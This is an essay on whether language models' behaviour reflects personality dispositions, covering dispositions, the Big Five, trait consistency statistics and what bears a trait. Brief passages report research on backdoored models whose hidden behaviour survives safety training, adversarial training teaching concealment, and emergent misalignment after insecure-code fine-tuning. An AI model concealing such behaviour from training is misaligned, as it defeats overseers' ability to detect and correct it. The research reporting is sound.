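# Whether the Behavioural Traits of Language Models Are Personality Dispositions

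## Personality traits, dispositions and how a language model comes to behave

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Products that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write software and hold long conversations. People who use several of them soon notice differences in how they behave, such as one agreeing too readily or another apologising too often. Researchers and users often describe these differences in terms of human personality, and some also use terms for mental disorders. Whether these terms fit depends on what they mean when applied to people and on how a model comes to produce its text.

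Suppose an assistant receives a hundred requests to fix faulty code. It answers ninety-nine of them calmly, including several where its first attempts fail. In the other conversation, after a long run of failures, it berates itself at length, calls itself worthless and abandons the code. The model could have a single trait, a calmness that gives way after enough failures. It could instead have two traits, calmness and a despair that rarely appears. Or the outburst could be a malfunction that reveals nothing about the model's character.

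Johns Hopkins Guides' *Personality*, a reference entry for clinicians, describes an even-tempered patient who becomes anxious during the crushing chest pain of a heart attack. This anxiety is a state, meaning how a person thinks, feels or acts at one moment, and it does not make the patient a worrier. Someone who rushes to the emergency department with every ache, whatever the real danger, may have high trait anxiety. The two patients could look exactly alike during a heart attack, but they would differ in how they behave on other days and in how easily they become alarmed.

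### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without showing it. The standard example is the fragility of a glass, which has a triggering condition (a blow), a manifestation (shattering) and an underlying basis (the molecular structure that combines with the blow to cause the shattering). Ryle, whose 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* brought the term into general philosophical use, pointed out that a glass may be brittle without ever breaking, because calling it brittle means that it would break if something struck it. He treated qualities of character the same way, so a habitual smoker is still a smoker while asleep or at a funeral.

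This suggests a simple definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives along with counterexamples. An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. The definition fails in both directions, and both failures matter when inferring dispositions from behaviour.

A disposition is masked when something stops it from showing without removing it. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow but is still fragile, because the packing blocks the process that leads from blow to break and leaves the structure of the glass unchanged. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, extends the point to temperament. An irascible man who believes that anger is a sin bites his tongue when someone annoys him, but he remains irascible. Bird compares him with a man who, at the first provocation, takes a fast-acting drug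 that makes him placid. Both men would look equally mild to an onlooker, but the drug removes the irascibility itself before it can show. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink, after C. B. Martin's example of a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead the instant a conductor touches it.

The definition also attributes dispositions to things that lack them. In an example of David Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Striking the dish would lead to its destruction, but the dish has no disposition to break.

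Language models offer obvious candidates for both roles. An instruction from the company that runs the model, or a filter that withholds certain replies, could act as packing. A user who asks for a page of despair and gets it resembles the man who hates styrofoam, because the request accounts for the despair. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's account of character to language models, argues that the outputs testers happen to sample could come from more than one set of dispositions. It cites 2024 experiments on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The behaviour could survive later safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which gives a model inputs meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour, could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it.

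A disposition also does not have to show every time its conditions hold. A text on the website Generative Science contrasts "sure-fire" dispositions, such as the solubility of salt, with probabilistic ones, such as the disposition of a radioactive nucleus to decay. A 1982 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the underlying basis of a probabilistic disposition only to be sufficient for the manifestation to have the relevant chance of occurring. A tendency to rare outbursts can therefore be as real a disposition as constant calm, but it is much easier to miss. If a model breaks down in one conversation in a hundred, independently each time, a tester who runs a hundred conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no breakdown (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the rate is 3%, that chance is still about 5%.

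David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose a definition that handles most of these cases. They hold that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case is a complete scenario that specifies everything causally relevant. A packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the other scenarios in which something strikes it, and one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater share of cases. According to the encyclopedia, however, there are infinitely many cases and no settled way to weigh them. This is a practical problem for the imagined assistant, because whether it is "disposed to despair" depends on which conversations one counts. It despairs in 1% of its coding conversations, but it might despair in half of those that contain twenty failures in a row.

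Ryle warned that simple examples of dispositions can mislead. He called brittleness a single-track disposition because it shows itself in one nearly uniform way, whereas the dispositions that interest us in people can take indefinitely many forms. To convey the particular pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice*, Ryle wrote, Jane Austen had to show her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a thousand different situations. A single performance is therefore weak evidence of such a disposition. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, it may be skill or luck. Spectators find out by watching whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and by listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. If a drunkard plays one devastating move at chess but most of his other moves break the rules, nobody credits him with cleverness.

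Ryle's term also conflates capacity, or what something can do, with tendency, two notions that Place distinguishes in *Dispositions*. The distinction matters here because a capable language model can write a convincing passage of despair whenever someone asks for one, but this capacity doesn't show whether the model tends to write such passages unasked.

### Personality traits and the Big Five

A personality trait is a disposition that lasts, shows across many situations, and distinguishes one individual from another. Noba's textbook chapter *Personality Traits* notes, for example, that people who are talkative at home tend to be talkative at work, and that those who are talkative at thirty tend to be talkative at forty. Walking on two feet is at least as consistent, but it is not a personality trait, because nearly everyone does it. Traits also vary by degree. Most people score near the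 middle on extraversion and few score at either end, so "introvert" and "extravert" refer to ranges on a scale rather than two types of person.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, collect six features that recur in psychologists' definitions of a trait, and judge that language models' answers to personality tests fully meet none of them. A trait, on this list, is:

- internal, a factor within the individual that nobody observes directly;
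- stable over time, changing slowly if at all;
- consistent across situations, although its expression can vary;
- different between individuals;
- predictive of behaviour, because it influences what the individual does;
- useful as a summary of how the individual behaves.

Some psychologists treat a trait as an internal feature that causes behaviour, while others treat it as a description that leaves the cause open. The second view is more modest but still reasonable, because people can recognise a disposition without knowing its cause. For example, they knew which dishes were fragile long before anyone could explain fragility in terms of molecules.

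The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (care and hard work), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trusting others and going along with them) and neuroticism (proneness to worry, anger and sadness). Psychologists derived these from dictionary words rather than from a theory, on the hypothesis that a language comes to have words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found 17,953 such words in an unabridged Webster's, as Johnson (2023) recounts in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*. Excluding words for temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and the like left about 4,500. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes the later work. Raymond Cattell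 cut the list to 35 variables, mainly because calculation was so expensive in the 1940s, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together across people and replaces each group with one underlying dimension. He believed he had found 12 factors, but when Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples in 1961, they found five. Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981, and in 1990 he recovered the same five from people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 adjectives, which was some evidence that Cattell's short list had not produced them. Openness is less settled than the other four; in Dutch studies it leans towards unconventionality and rebelliousness. All of this work summarises how people differ from one another, in words that people coined for the purpose, so differences among language models need not fall along the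 same five dimensions.

### How a language model produces its behaviour

The counterpart of the glass's molecular structure in a language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues a text in the same style, whether that text is a scientific paper or a quarrel. It can simulate a great many personas, which are characters with consistent traits and styles.

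Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant with particular manners and values. Developers train the network on example conversations, then reinforce the kinds of answer that human raters or other models score highly. One character, the assistant persona, becomes the default. Post-training adjusts the parameters that the base model already had, so the ability to simulate other characters does not simply vanish. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares training with the history of reward or reinforcement that fixes an animal's dispositions. A frog's snap at a small black object counts as a failure if the object is not a fly, because catching flies established the snapping. By the same reasoning, one would have to look at what a model's training stabilised to say when its behaviour has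 failed.

In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and only the text given to the network changes from one conversation to the next. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. It holds the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, so if the model writes one sentence of self-reproach, it can become more likely to write another. A model carries nothing over from one conversation to another unless the surrounding software puts saved notes into the window. The window usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or developer that the user normally does not see.

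Those instructions can change a model's manner a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares models' values by having them judge one another's answers, tested five models from different companies under each of five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for the other 21%. The 21% is evidence that models differ in ways that persist when the prompt changes. The exact split depends on the prompts and models tested, and more similar prompts would probably have accounted for less of the variance.

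Chance enters at the last step. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software usually converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. A low value concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens, and a high value spreads it out. The drawn token joins the text, and the process repeats. This is why the same prompt gives different answers on different occasions. If at some point in a conversation the model gives a probability of 2% to a token that opens a sentence of self-reproach, about one run in fifty will go that way from there, and the network is identical in all fifty.

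### Disposition and disorder as separate questions

A tester could investigate whether the imagined assistant's outburst manifests a disposition much as Ryle's spectators assess the marksman, by running the conversation many times and varying the wording, the system prompt and the number of failures. If the self-reproach recurs at a steady rate, and more often as failures mount, the model has a disposition with a recognisable trigger. To count as a personality trait, the disposition would also have to appear outside coding and distinguish this model from others.

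The other question is whether the outburst is a disorder. Observing it repeatedly cannot answer this, because calling a behaviour disordered requires a standard by which it is unusual or faulty. Theories of disorder disagree about what that standard should be, and nobody has yet established how language models normally vary.

In people, a lasting disposition and a disorder can occur separately. A shy woman has a lasting disposition but no disorder, while a man delirious with fever is ill for a week without having a delirious personality. Likewise, a model that apologises in every conversation may have a stable disposition that nobody has reason to call pathological. Another model may print gibberish for an afternoon because of an error in the software that serves it, which is a malfunction but is not evidence of how the network is disposed to behave.

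## How a stable trait can produce variable behaviour

People with lasting traits still behave very differently from one hour to the next. A sociable man keeps quiet at a funeral, and a careful student hands in one essay late. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about how much variation is compatible with a trait. The statistics they developed work for any individual whose behaviour can be recorded many times, which is easy to do with language models.

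### The person-situation debate

In a 1929 study, Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp to see whether those who were more outgoing than the others in one situation were also more outgoing in the rest. He collected daily records of behaviours such as how much of the time each boy talked at meals and how much he worked or played alone. He was studying cross-situational consistency, the degree to which individuals keep their rank order on a behaviour from one situation to another. Psychologists measure it with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when neither helps predict the other. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that Newcomb's correlations averaged about 0.14.

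Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* had made the problem famous. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a trait score from a questionnaire and behaviour measured in some other way. At 0.30, the trait score accounts for only 9% (0.30²) of the variance (the average squared distance of scores from their mean) in the behaviour. Many psychologists took Mischel to mean that situations govern behaviour and that personality hardly matters, and the argument lasted into the early 1980s.

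One reply was that a correlation of 0.30 is larger than it sounds. Richard Nisbett raised the supposed ceiling to 0.40 in 1980, and Funder notes that correlations in this range are about as large as the effects of situations in some of social psychology's best-known studies. Predictions of which of two things a person will do are correct in 65 to 70% of cases with correlations this large, compared with 50% for guessing. Trait scores also predict important outcomes over a whole life. This reply does not address the low consistency of behaviour from one situation to the next, which Seymour Epstein took up in 1979.

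### Averages over many occasions

Epstein showed that measurements of several kinds of response become more reliable when averaged over more occasions, as Diener and Larsen (1984) recount in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*. A single act has many causes specific to that moment, such as a bad night's sleep or a rude remark. Over many occasions their effects tend to cancel out, leaving whatever the occasions have in common.

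A formula from the early twentieth century, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the size of the effect. If r is the correlation between one occasion and another, the correlation between an average of k occasions and an average of k fresh ones is

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If every occasion is scaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of k occasions has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because the k variances add up to k and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of occasions adds r. The covariance between that sum and the sum of k fresh occasions is k²r. Dividing this covariance by the variance gives the formula.

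With r = 0.3, an average over ten occasions has a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81, and an average over twenty has 6/6.7 = 0.90. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would give about 0.77 for averages over 21 situations. People therefore differ reliably in how outgoing they are on average, although a boy's behaviour at meals is a poor guide to his behaviour on the playing field.

The r in the formula is the correlation between behaviour on one occasion and behaviour on another, whereas Mischel's coefficient is the correlation between a questionnaire and behaviour, which averaging raises less. If both correlations are 0.3, similar algebra gives a correlation of 0.49 between the questionnaire and the average of ten occasions. Averaging more occasions could not raise it above 0.55.

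Averaging a person's past behaviour still does not predict a single act well. With r = 0.3, a person's average over twenty occasions correlates at only 0.52 with their behaviour on the twenty-first. Even their exact long-run average would correlate at only √0.3 ≈ 0.55, leaving 70% of the variance in single acts unexplained. For example, an employer can learn from a year's records that one clerk is more punctual than another and still have little idea which of them will be late tomorrow.

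A tester can easily run a language model through a thousand conversations, whereas few psychologists can observe a person a thousand times. By the same arithmetic, if r is only 0.01, averages over a thousand conversations still correlate at 0.91. Models could therefore keep the same order on average distress across repeated tests even if the choice of model accounted for just 1% of the variation between single conversations. Repeatable averages show that the models differ, but the difference may be too small to matter to users. The conversations would also have to differ in content, because a thousand runs of one prompt average out the chance in the model's choice of tokens but don't show how it responds to other prompts.

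### Traits as distributions of states

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that variation in a person's behaviour is part of the trait itself. To study this, researchers have people carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their recent behaviour several times a day on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Each rating records a state, and Fleeson defines the trait as the whole distribution of these states, including its centre, spread and shape. On this account, an extravert acts in extraverted ways more often than most people do but also has plenty of quiet hours.

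*How Stable, Really?* summarises a set of such studies by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who found more variation within people than between them and wrote that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". According to *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, however, each person varies around a central point that stays much the same from week to week, and people differ both in where that point lies and in how widely they vary around it.

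How much a person varies can count as part of their personality only if it is also stable over time. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* compared people's neuroticism, extraversion and openness across two consecutive weeks. Their average levels correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 between the weeks. Their standard deviations, which measure how far a person's scores typically lie from that person's own average, correlated at 0.67 to 0.82. So people who fluctuate more than others in one week tend to do so in the next, though how much they fluctuate is less stable than their average level.

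Some of the stability in how much a person's behaviour varies may come from their stable average. Someone who is nearly always calm, for example, scores near the bottom of an anxiety scale and has little room to vary, so a stable low average will produce a stable small spread. Showing that spread is a trait in its own right would require comparing individuals who have the same average.

### If-then patterns

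Mischel drew a different lesson from the low correlations. He and Yuichi Shoda argued that averaging discards information about where and when a person acts in a certain way. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather. Elsewhere, Mischel describes two people who are equally aggressive on average but would seem different to almost anyone who knew them. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse.

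Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested the idea at another summer camp, with children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded what the child did in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out. The researchers expressed each child's behaviour relative to the average for all the children in that situation. This removed the situation's general effect, such as teasing making most children more aggressive. If traits were only average levels of behaviour, the remaining variation would be noise, and a child's pattern in one set of records would not resemble that child's pattern in another.

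The patterns recurred to different degrees. The average correlation between a child's two patterns was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than most when another child made a friendly approach. Another was most aggressive when others were friendly, and about as aggressive as the other children when warned. Mischel and Shoda describe each child by a set of if-then statements, such as "if an adult warns this child, then the child becomes aggressive".

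They also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than other students. But their if-then patterns were stable, with a correlation near 0.5, while the patterns of students who considered themselves inconsistent were hardly stable. People who call themselves consistent may be noticing that they react the same way whenever the same kind of situation comes up.

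Funder is less impressed by if-then patterns. He cites a 2008 study by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which general dispositions had a stability of around 0.80 and if-then patterns about 0.30. Part of the gap is statistical, because a pattern is what remains after subtracting the general level, and the remainder contains proportionally more error. He also doubts that very narrow traits explain much. Explaining someone's dominance in business meetings by a tendency to be dominant in business meetings is circular. A broad trait such as extraversion can be refuted, because it leads us to expect that a person with many friends will also be energetic and like loud music.

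Funder's objection applies to the obvious if-then description of the imagined assistant that berates itself after a long run of coding failures. "If twenty attempts fail, then it despairs" only restates what testers saw, unless it also correctly predicts something new, such as the model despairing when a user rejects its poems twenty times.

### Stable level, situation and noise

Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines these ideas in one equation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write it as

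Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where Y is the behaviour on one occasion, τ is the individual's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. For the imagined assistant, τ would be its usual calm and s(X) the extra distress that a run of failures brings. The noise term covers everything else, including errors by whoever scores the conversation.

Experiments on people cannot directly separate noise from the response to a situation, because nobody can live through the same moment twice. With a language model, a tester can replay an identical conversation a hundred times, and the replies then differ almost entirely because of the random draw of tokens. This makes the noise measurable, but the word "noise" can mislead. If the model breaks down in 2% of replays, those breakdowns count as part of ε in the equation, even though a steady rate of breakdowns is itself a disposition.

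The equation leads to a single number for how far behaviour depends on who is behaving. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variation in a measure that lies between individuals rather than within them:

ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(s) + Var(ε))

An ICC of 1 would mean that everyone always behaves at their own fixed level, and an ICC of 0 would mean that everyone has the same level. In the simplest case, the ICC equals the correlation between two single occasions, so the r of 0.3 used above means that 30% of the variation is between people. The ICC is lower when the sample contains more similar individuals or more varied situations. The share of variance that *EigenBench* attributed to the choice of model is a similar measure.

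In studies of daily life, roughly a third to two thirds of the variation in human behaviour and experience lies between people. Among the older adults, this share was 54 to 67% for trait-related experiences and 31 to 55% for behaviours. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* found shares for Big Five states ranging from 48% for extraversion to 58% for agreeableness.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for Reddit users. The study took three posts by each of 1,667 users, all three in different discussion forums. Software extracted features of the language in each post, and GPT-4o used them to answer psychological questionnaires as if it were the person who wrote the post. On average over 26 scales, 26 to 28% of the variation lay between people and the rest within them.

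Those percentages contain a large error, which the paper partly acknowledges. With only three posts per person, the variance of people's averages includes chance variation. If the scores were entirely random, averages of three would still vary from person to person, with a third of the variance of single posts. Mistaking this for a real difference between people would give an ICC of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, almost exactly what the study found. When Harry and Feng later applied a correction to the Big Five scores from the same posts, the share between people fell to about 1%.

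Situations do not necessarily account for the other 99%, because the ICC counts measurement error as variation within people, and this measure contained a lot of it. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two methods' scores on the same scale correlated at an average of only 0.06. The daily-life studies are a better guide to how much people vary, although they rely on self-reports.

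Harry and colleagues, who ran the Reddit study, also tested language models and concluded that they are "state-blind". They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas. Each model answered every question seven times, once with no profile and six times when told to respond as a person with a certain psychological profile, such as an anxious person in need of reassurance or a confident high achiever. A program then compared the meanings of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding a profile changed the answers by about 0.21 on average, and by nearly the same amount for every profile.

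"State-blind" overstates this result. Answers given under two profiles can be equally far from the answers given without a profile and still differ from each other, as these did. Even the two profiles with the most similar answers scored 0.83, not much above the 0.78 to 0.79 for the profiles that departed furthest from the no-profile answers. In one example, Llama gave a worried answer as the anxious person and a joking, dismissive one as a sceptic. Still, the test suggests that these models' answers, particularly those of GPT-4o and Qwen, differ less between characters than one would expect from people with such different profiles.

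Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, play the Reddit users. They gave it a fixed description of each person and asked it to rate that person's behaviour in different forums. Differences between the characters accounted for 80 to 91% of the variation in these ratings, depending on whether the prompt also mentioned the forum. The figure for the real users was 1%, but this comparison exaggerates the contrast because the model's direct ratings contain much less measurement error than scores inferred from posts. Still, 80 to 91% is well above any figure in the daily-life studies. A character whose traits are stated in every prompt behaves more uniformly than a person does, but this uniformity comes from the prompt, so it is weak evidence about any trait of the model's own.

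### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose two language models, A and B, each hold many conversations, and a judge scores every conversation for distress from 0 to 10. Both models average 2, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 2 for B. A score of 5 is therefore three standard deviations above average for A and one and a half for B. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of A's conversations score above 5, compared with about 6.7% of B's.

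A tester who compared averages would find no difference between these models. An ICC would not reveal one either, because with equal averages all the variation lies within the models and the ICC is 0. Yet if B produced about 67 such conversations in every new thousand and A about one, B would have a stable tendency that A lacks, and its variability would itself be the disposition. Fleeson's account allows for this because it counts the spread of the distribution as part of a trait. Since the averages are equal, the difference in spread cannot be explained by one model scoring closer to the bottom of the scale.

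The bell curve is a simplification. With B's average and spread, it would put 16% of scores below zero, which is impossible on this scale, so real scores would probably cluster near the bottom with a long tail above. The shape of the distribution affects how often scores exceed 5. For example, a model that scores 1⅓ in nine conversations out of ten and 8 in the tenth also has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, but it exceeds 5 in 10% of its conversations.

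A tester would then want to know how the tenth conversation differs from the others. If the outbursts always occur in conversations with a long run of failures, the model has an if-then pattern, and someone who knows the pattern can predict them. If replaying the same conversation sometimes yields an 8 and sometimes a 1, the disposition is probabilistic, and the tester can predict only how often outbursts occur.

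### Variation that counts against a disposition

Averages, spreads and if-then patterns can all express a trait, but only if they repeat. Without that requirement, any behaviour could seem to confirm a trait. A tester might rank ten models by average distress on one set of conversations, then rank them again on a fresh set of the same kind. If the two rankings are unrelated, and each set was large enough to average out chance, the differences did not reflect dispositions. Spread should repeat too, so a model with unusually wide scores in one set should have them in the next. The two sets have to contain the same kinds of situation, because stable if-then patterns can reverse the ranking between, say, coding and conversation about grief.

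Variation also counts against a disposition when it follows changes in wording that have nothing to do with the trait. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models personality questionnaires more than once and with the items phrased differently. The models' scores varied more than the people's between sittings, and shifted with the phrasing. If a model scores as calm on one version of an item and anxious on another with the same meaning, its answers depend on the wording and are poor evidence of a trait, though the model could still behave consistently in actual conversations.

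These models were less consistent than people, but the characters that Claude Haiku 4.5 played were more consistent than people, probably because a trait stated in every prompt keeps the ratings stable. Even then, wording could disrupt the finer pattern of responses. Harry and Feng had the model simulate a survey about advertisements for clinical trials, with characters who differed in how much they trusted the healthcare system. The real survey had produced six estimates of how trust or distrust changed people's reaction to an advertisement about blood pressure. The simulated characters matched the direction of five of these estimates, but matched none when the researchers added one neutral sentence that named the advertisement's theme.

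Whether wording is irrelevant depends on the trait. "The test failed again" and "you have failed again, you useless machine" report the same result, but the insult could reasonably affect a model's distress, just as teasing affected the children at the camp. Swapping "often" for "frequently" should not affect it. An irrelevant change that raises every model's score by the same amount has little effect on a comparison, because the models keep their order, but one that changes their order makes the comparison unreliable.

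## What would bear the trait: the network, the character or the deployed system

The name of a language model can refer to the network, the character or the deployed system, and one of these may have a trait that another lacks. Newcomb did not face this problem when he observed 51 boys at a summer camp, because it was clear what counted as one boy.

Suppose a company builds two products on the same network. One is a coding tool whose system prompt contains instructions to be brief and factual. The other is a companion app whose system prompt describes a warm friend who talks openly about feelings. A user brings the same faulty program to both. After twenty failed attempts, the coding tool reports the latest error and suggests another approach, while the companion calls itself worthless. Because the two products share the same parameters, whether they differ in a trait depends on whether the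 trait belongs to the network, the character or the deployed system.

### Four candidates

Both products use the same trained network, and its dispositions cover both because the system prompt is one of the conditions under which they show. On this view, the coding prompt changes how the network behaves but not its dispositions, much as a sociable man may be quiet at a funeral.

The philosopher David Chalmers denies that a user of a language model is talking to the network. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. A model is an abstract function that could exist without running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one description. Staying the same is an advantage in a bearer of traits, because traits are supposed to last. The variation in behaviour is more of a problem, because a network might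 have no trait worth naming and be describable only by a long list of if-then statements.

The deployed system is the network together with its instructions, tools and memory. On this view, the two products are systems with different traits, which is how they would seem to their users. The company could change either system's trait overnight by editing a prompt. Some products also pass a conversation from one network to another, so a system may have a trait that none of its networks has alone. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the apparent goals of such systems may be a patchwork, since training, system prompts and users' requests all shape them.

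A third possibility is that the trait belongs to the character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. By this definition, the two products could share one self-critical character, with the coding prompt masking the trait but not changing it. Or the companion prompt could bring in a second character with different traits, in which case neither character has changed. The behaviour after twenty failures fits both descriptions, so a tester would have to check whether the products make the same choices in other situations, such as whether to admit a mistake that nobody has noticed.

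A character might not be confined to one network. Pillay (2026) reports in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi 2.5, several users asked it who it was and were told "I am Claude". Developers had trained several Chinese models partly on text from Claude. A shared name is poor evidence of shared traits, but a character defined by its traits and style could in principle appear in both models.

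The last candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the network as it runs in one conversation, though they also take seriously a character within one conversation and a character that spans all of a model's conversations. All three philosophers reject the hardware as a candidate, because servers in several cities may handle one conversation and a single processor may handle several at once.

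If each conversation is an individual, the calm coding session and the despairing companion are two individuals, and no trait has changed. But two sessions of the same product are also two individuals, which makes rare behaviour awkward to describe. Suppose the companion breaks down in 2% of replays of one conversation. Each replay would be a separate individual that began with the same 2% chance of breaking down, though only 2% of them did. That chance cannot be estimated from a single conversation, which is a practical reason for attributing such dispositions to something that persists across conversations.

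Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of the example in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Google's Gemma-3-27B thousands of pairs of tasks and recorded which task it chose, both with no persona prompt and with a description of an evil character in the user's message rather than a system prompt. The two sets of preferences correlated at −0.15, so they were nearly unrelated, with a slight tendency to be opposed.

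The researchers also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's preferences from the activity inside the network, using only the default character. When applied to the evil character, it predicted that character's preferences at 0.24, which is weak but better than −0.15. Its ratings were higher for harmless tasks than harmful ones with the default character, and the reverse with the evil one. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the network's activity on one task and subtracted it on the alternative. Averaged across six characters, the model chose the task about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% when they swapped the addition and subtraction.

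The network seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms to rank tasks for different characters, while the prompt largely determines which tasks rank highly. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all the characters and found no clear sign of one. For these preferences, the character is a better candidate than the network for what bears the trait, although the network has a stable way of responding to each prompt.

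### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) offers an explanation of how one network can behave in both ways. The text at the start of a conversation introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers. The network continues the dialogue with what such a speaker would plausibly write, drawing on all the characters in its training text. The user's messages then extend or overwrite the description, so a user can unintentionally lead a chatbot into playing a rejected lover or a menacing computer.

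They compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because it does not settle on a part in advance. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a language model with no hidden notes does not pick an object at the start as a person would, and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers. Similarly, many characters remain compatible with a conversation at any point, and each new token makes some less likely.

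On this account, the coding tool and the companion are two roles. The self-reproach is a trait of the companion role, and the network has no temperament for it to express. Shanahan and colleagues apply this even to chatbots that users have provoked into threats and abuse. They deny that such outbursts expose the system's real nature, arguing that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". However, their account is mainly about base models, and the products in the example run on a post-trained network.

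### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network first learns to simulate many characters because this helps it predict text, and that post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, the way to predict what the finished product will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

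The second step resembles updating a belief on evidence. Each training example contains a request and a reply, and it favours the characters that would have been likely to give that reply:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | request, character)

For example, suppose a base model gives equal odds to a patient Assistant and a self-critical one, and the patient one is twice as likely to reply calmly to failure. Training on ten calm replies would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the patient one, so the self-critical character would have a probability of about 0.1%. The system prompt also counts as evidence. If the companion prompt is a hundred times more likely to introduce a self-critical character than a patient one, the odds fall to about 10 to 1 and the probability rises to 9%. On this account, post-training leaves a distribution over characters, and the two products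 condition it on different prompts. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as only this kind of updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence, so the arithmetic is only a rough illustration.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from how training generalises. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This does not happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but writing it on request does not suggest bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the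 model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

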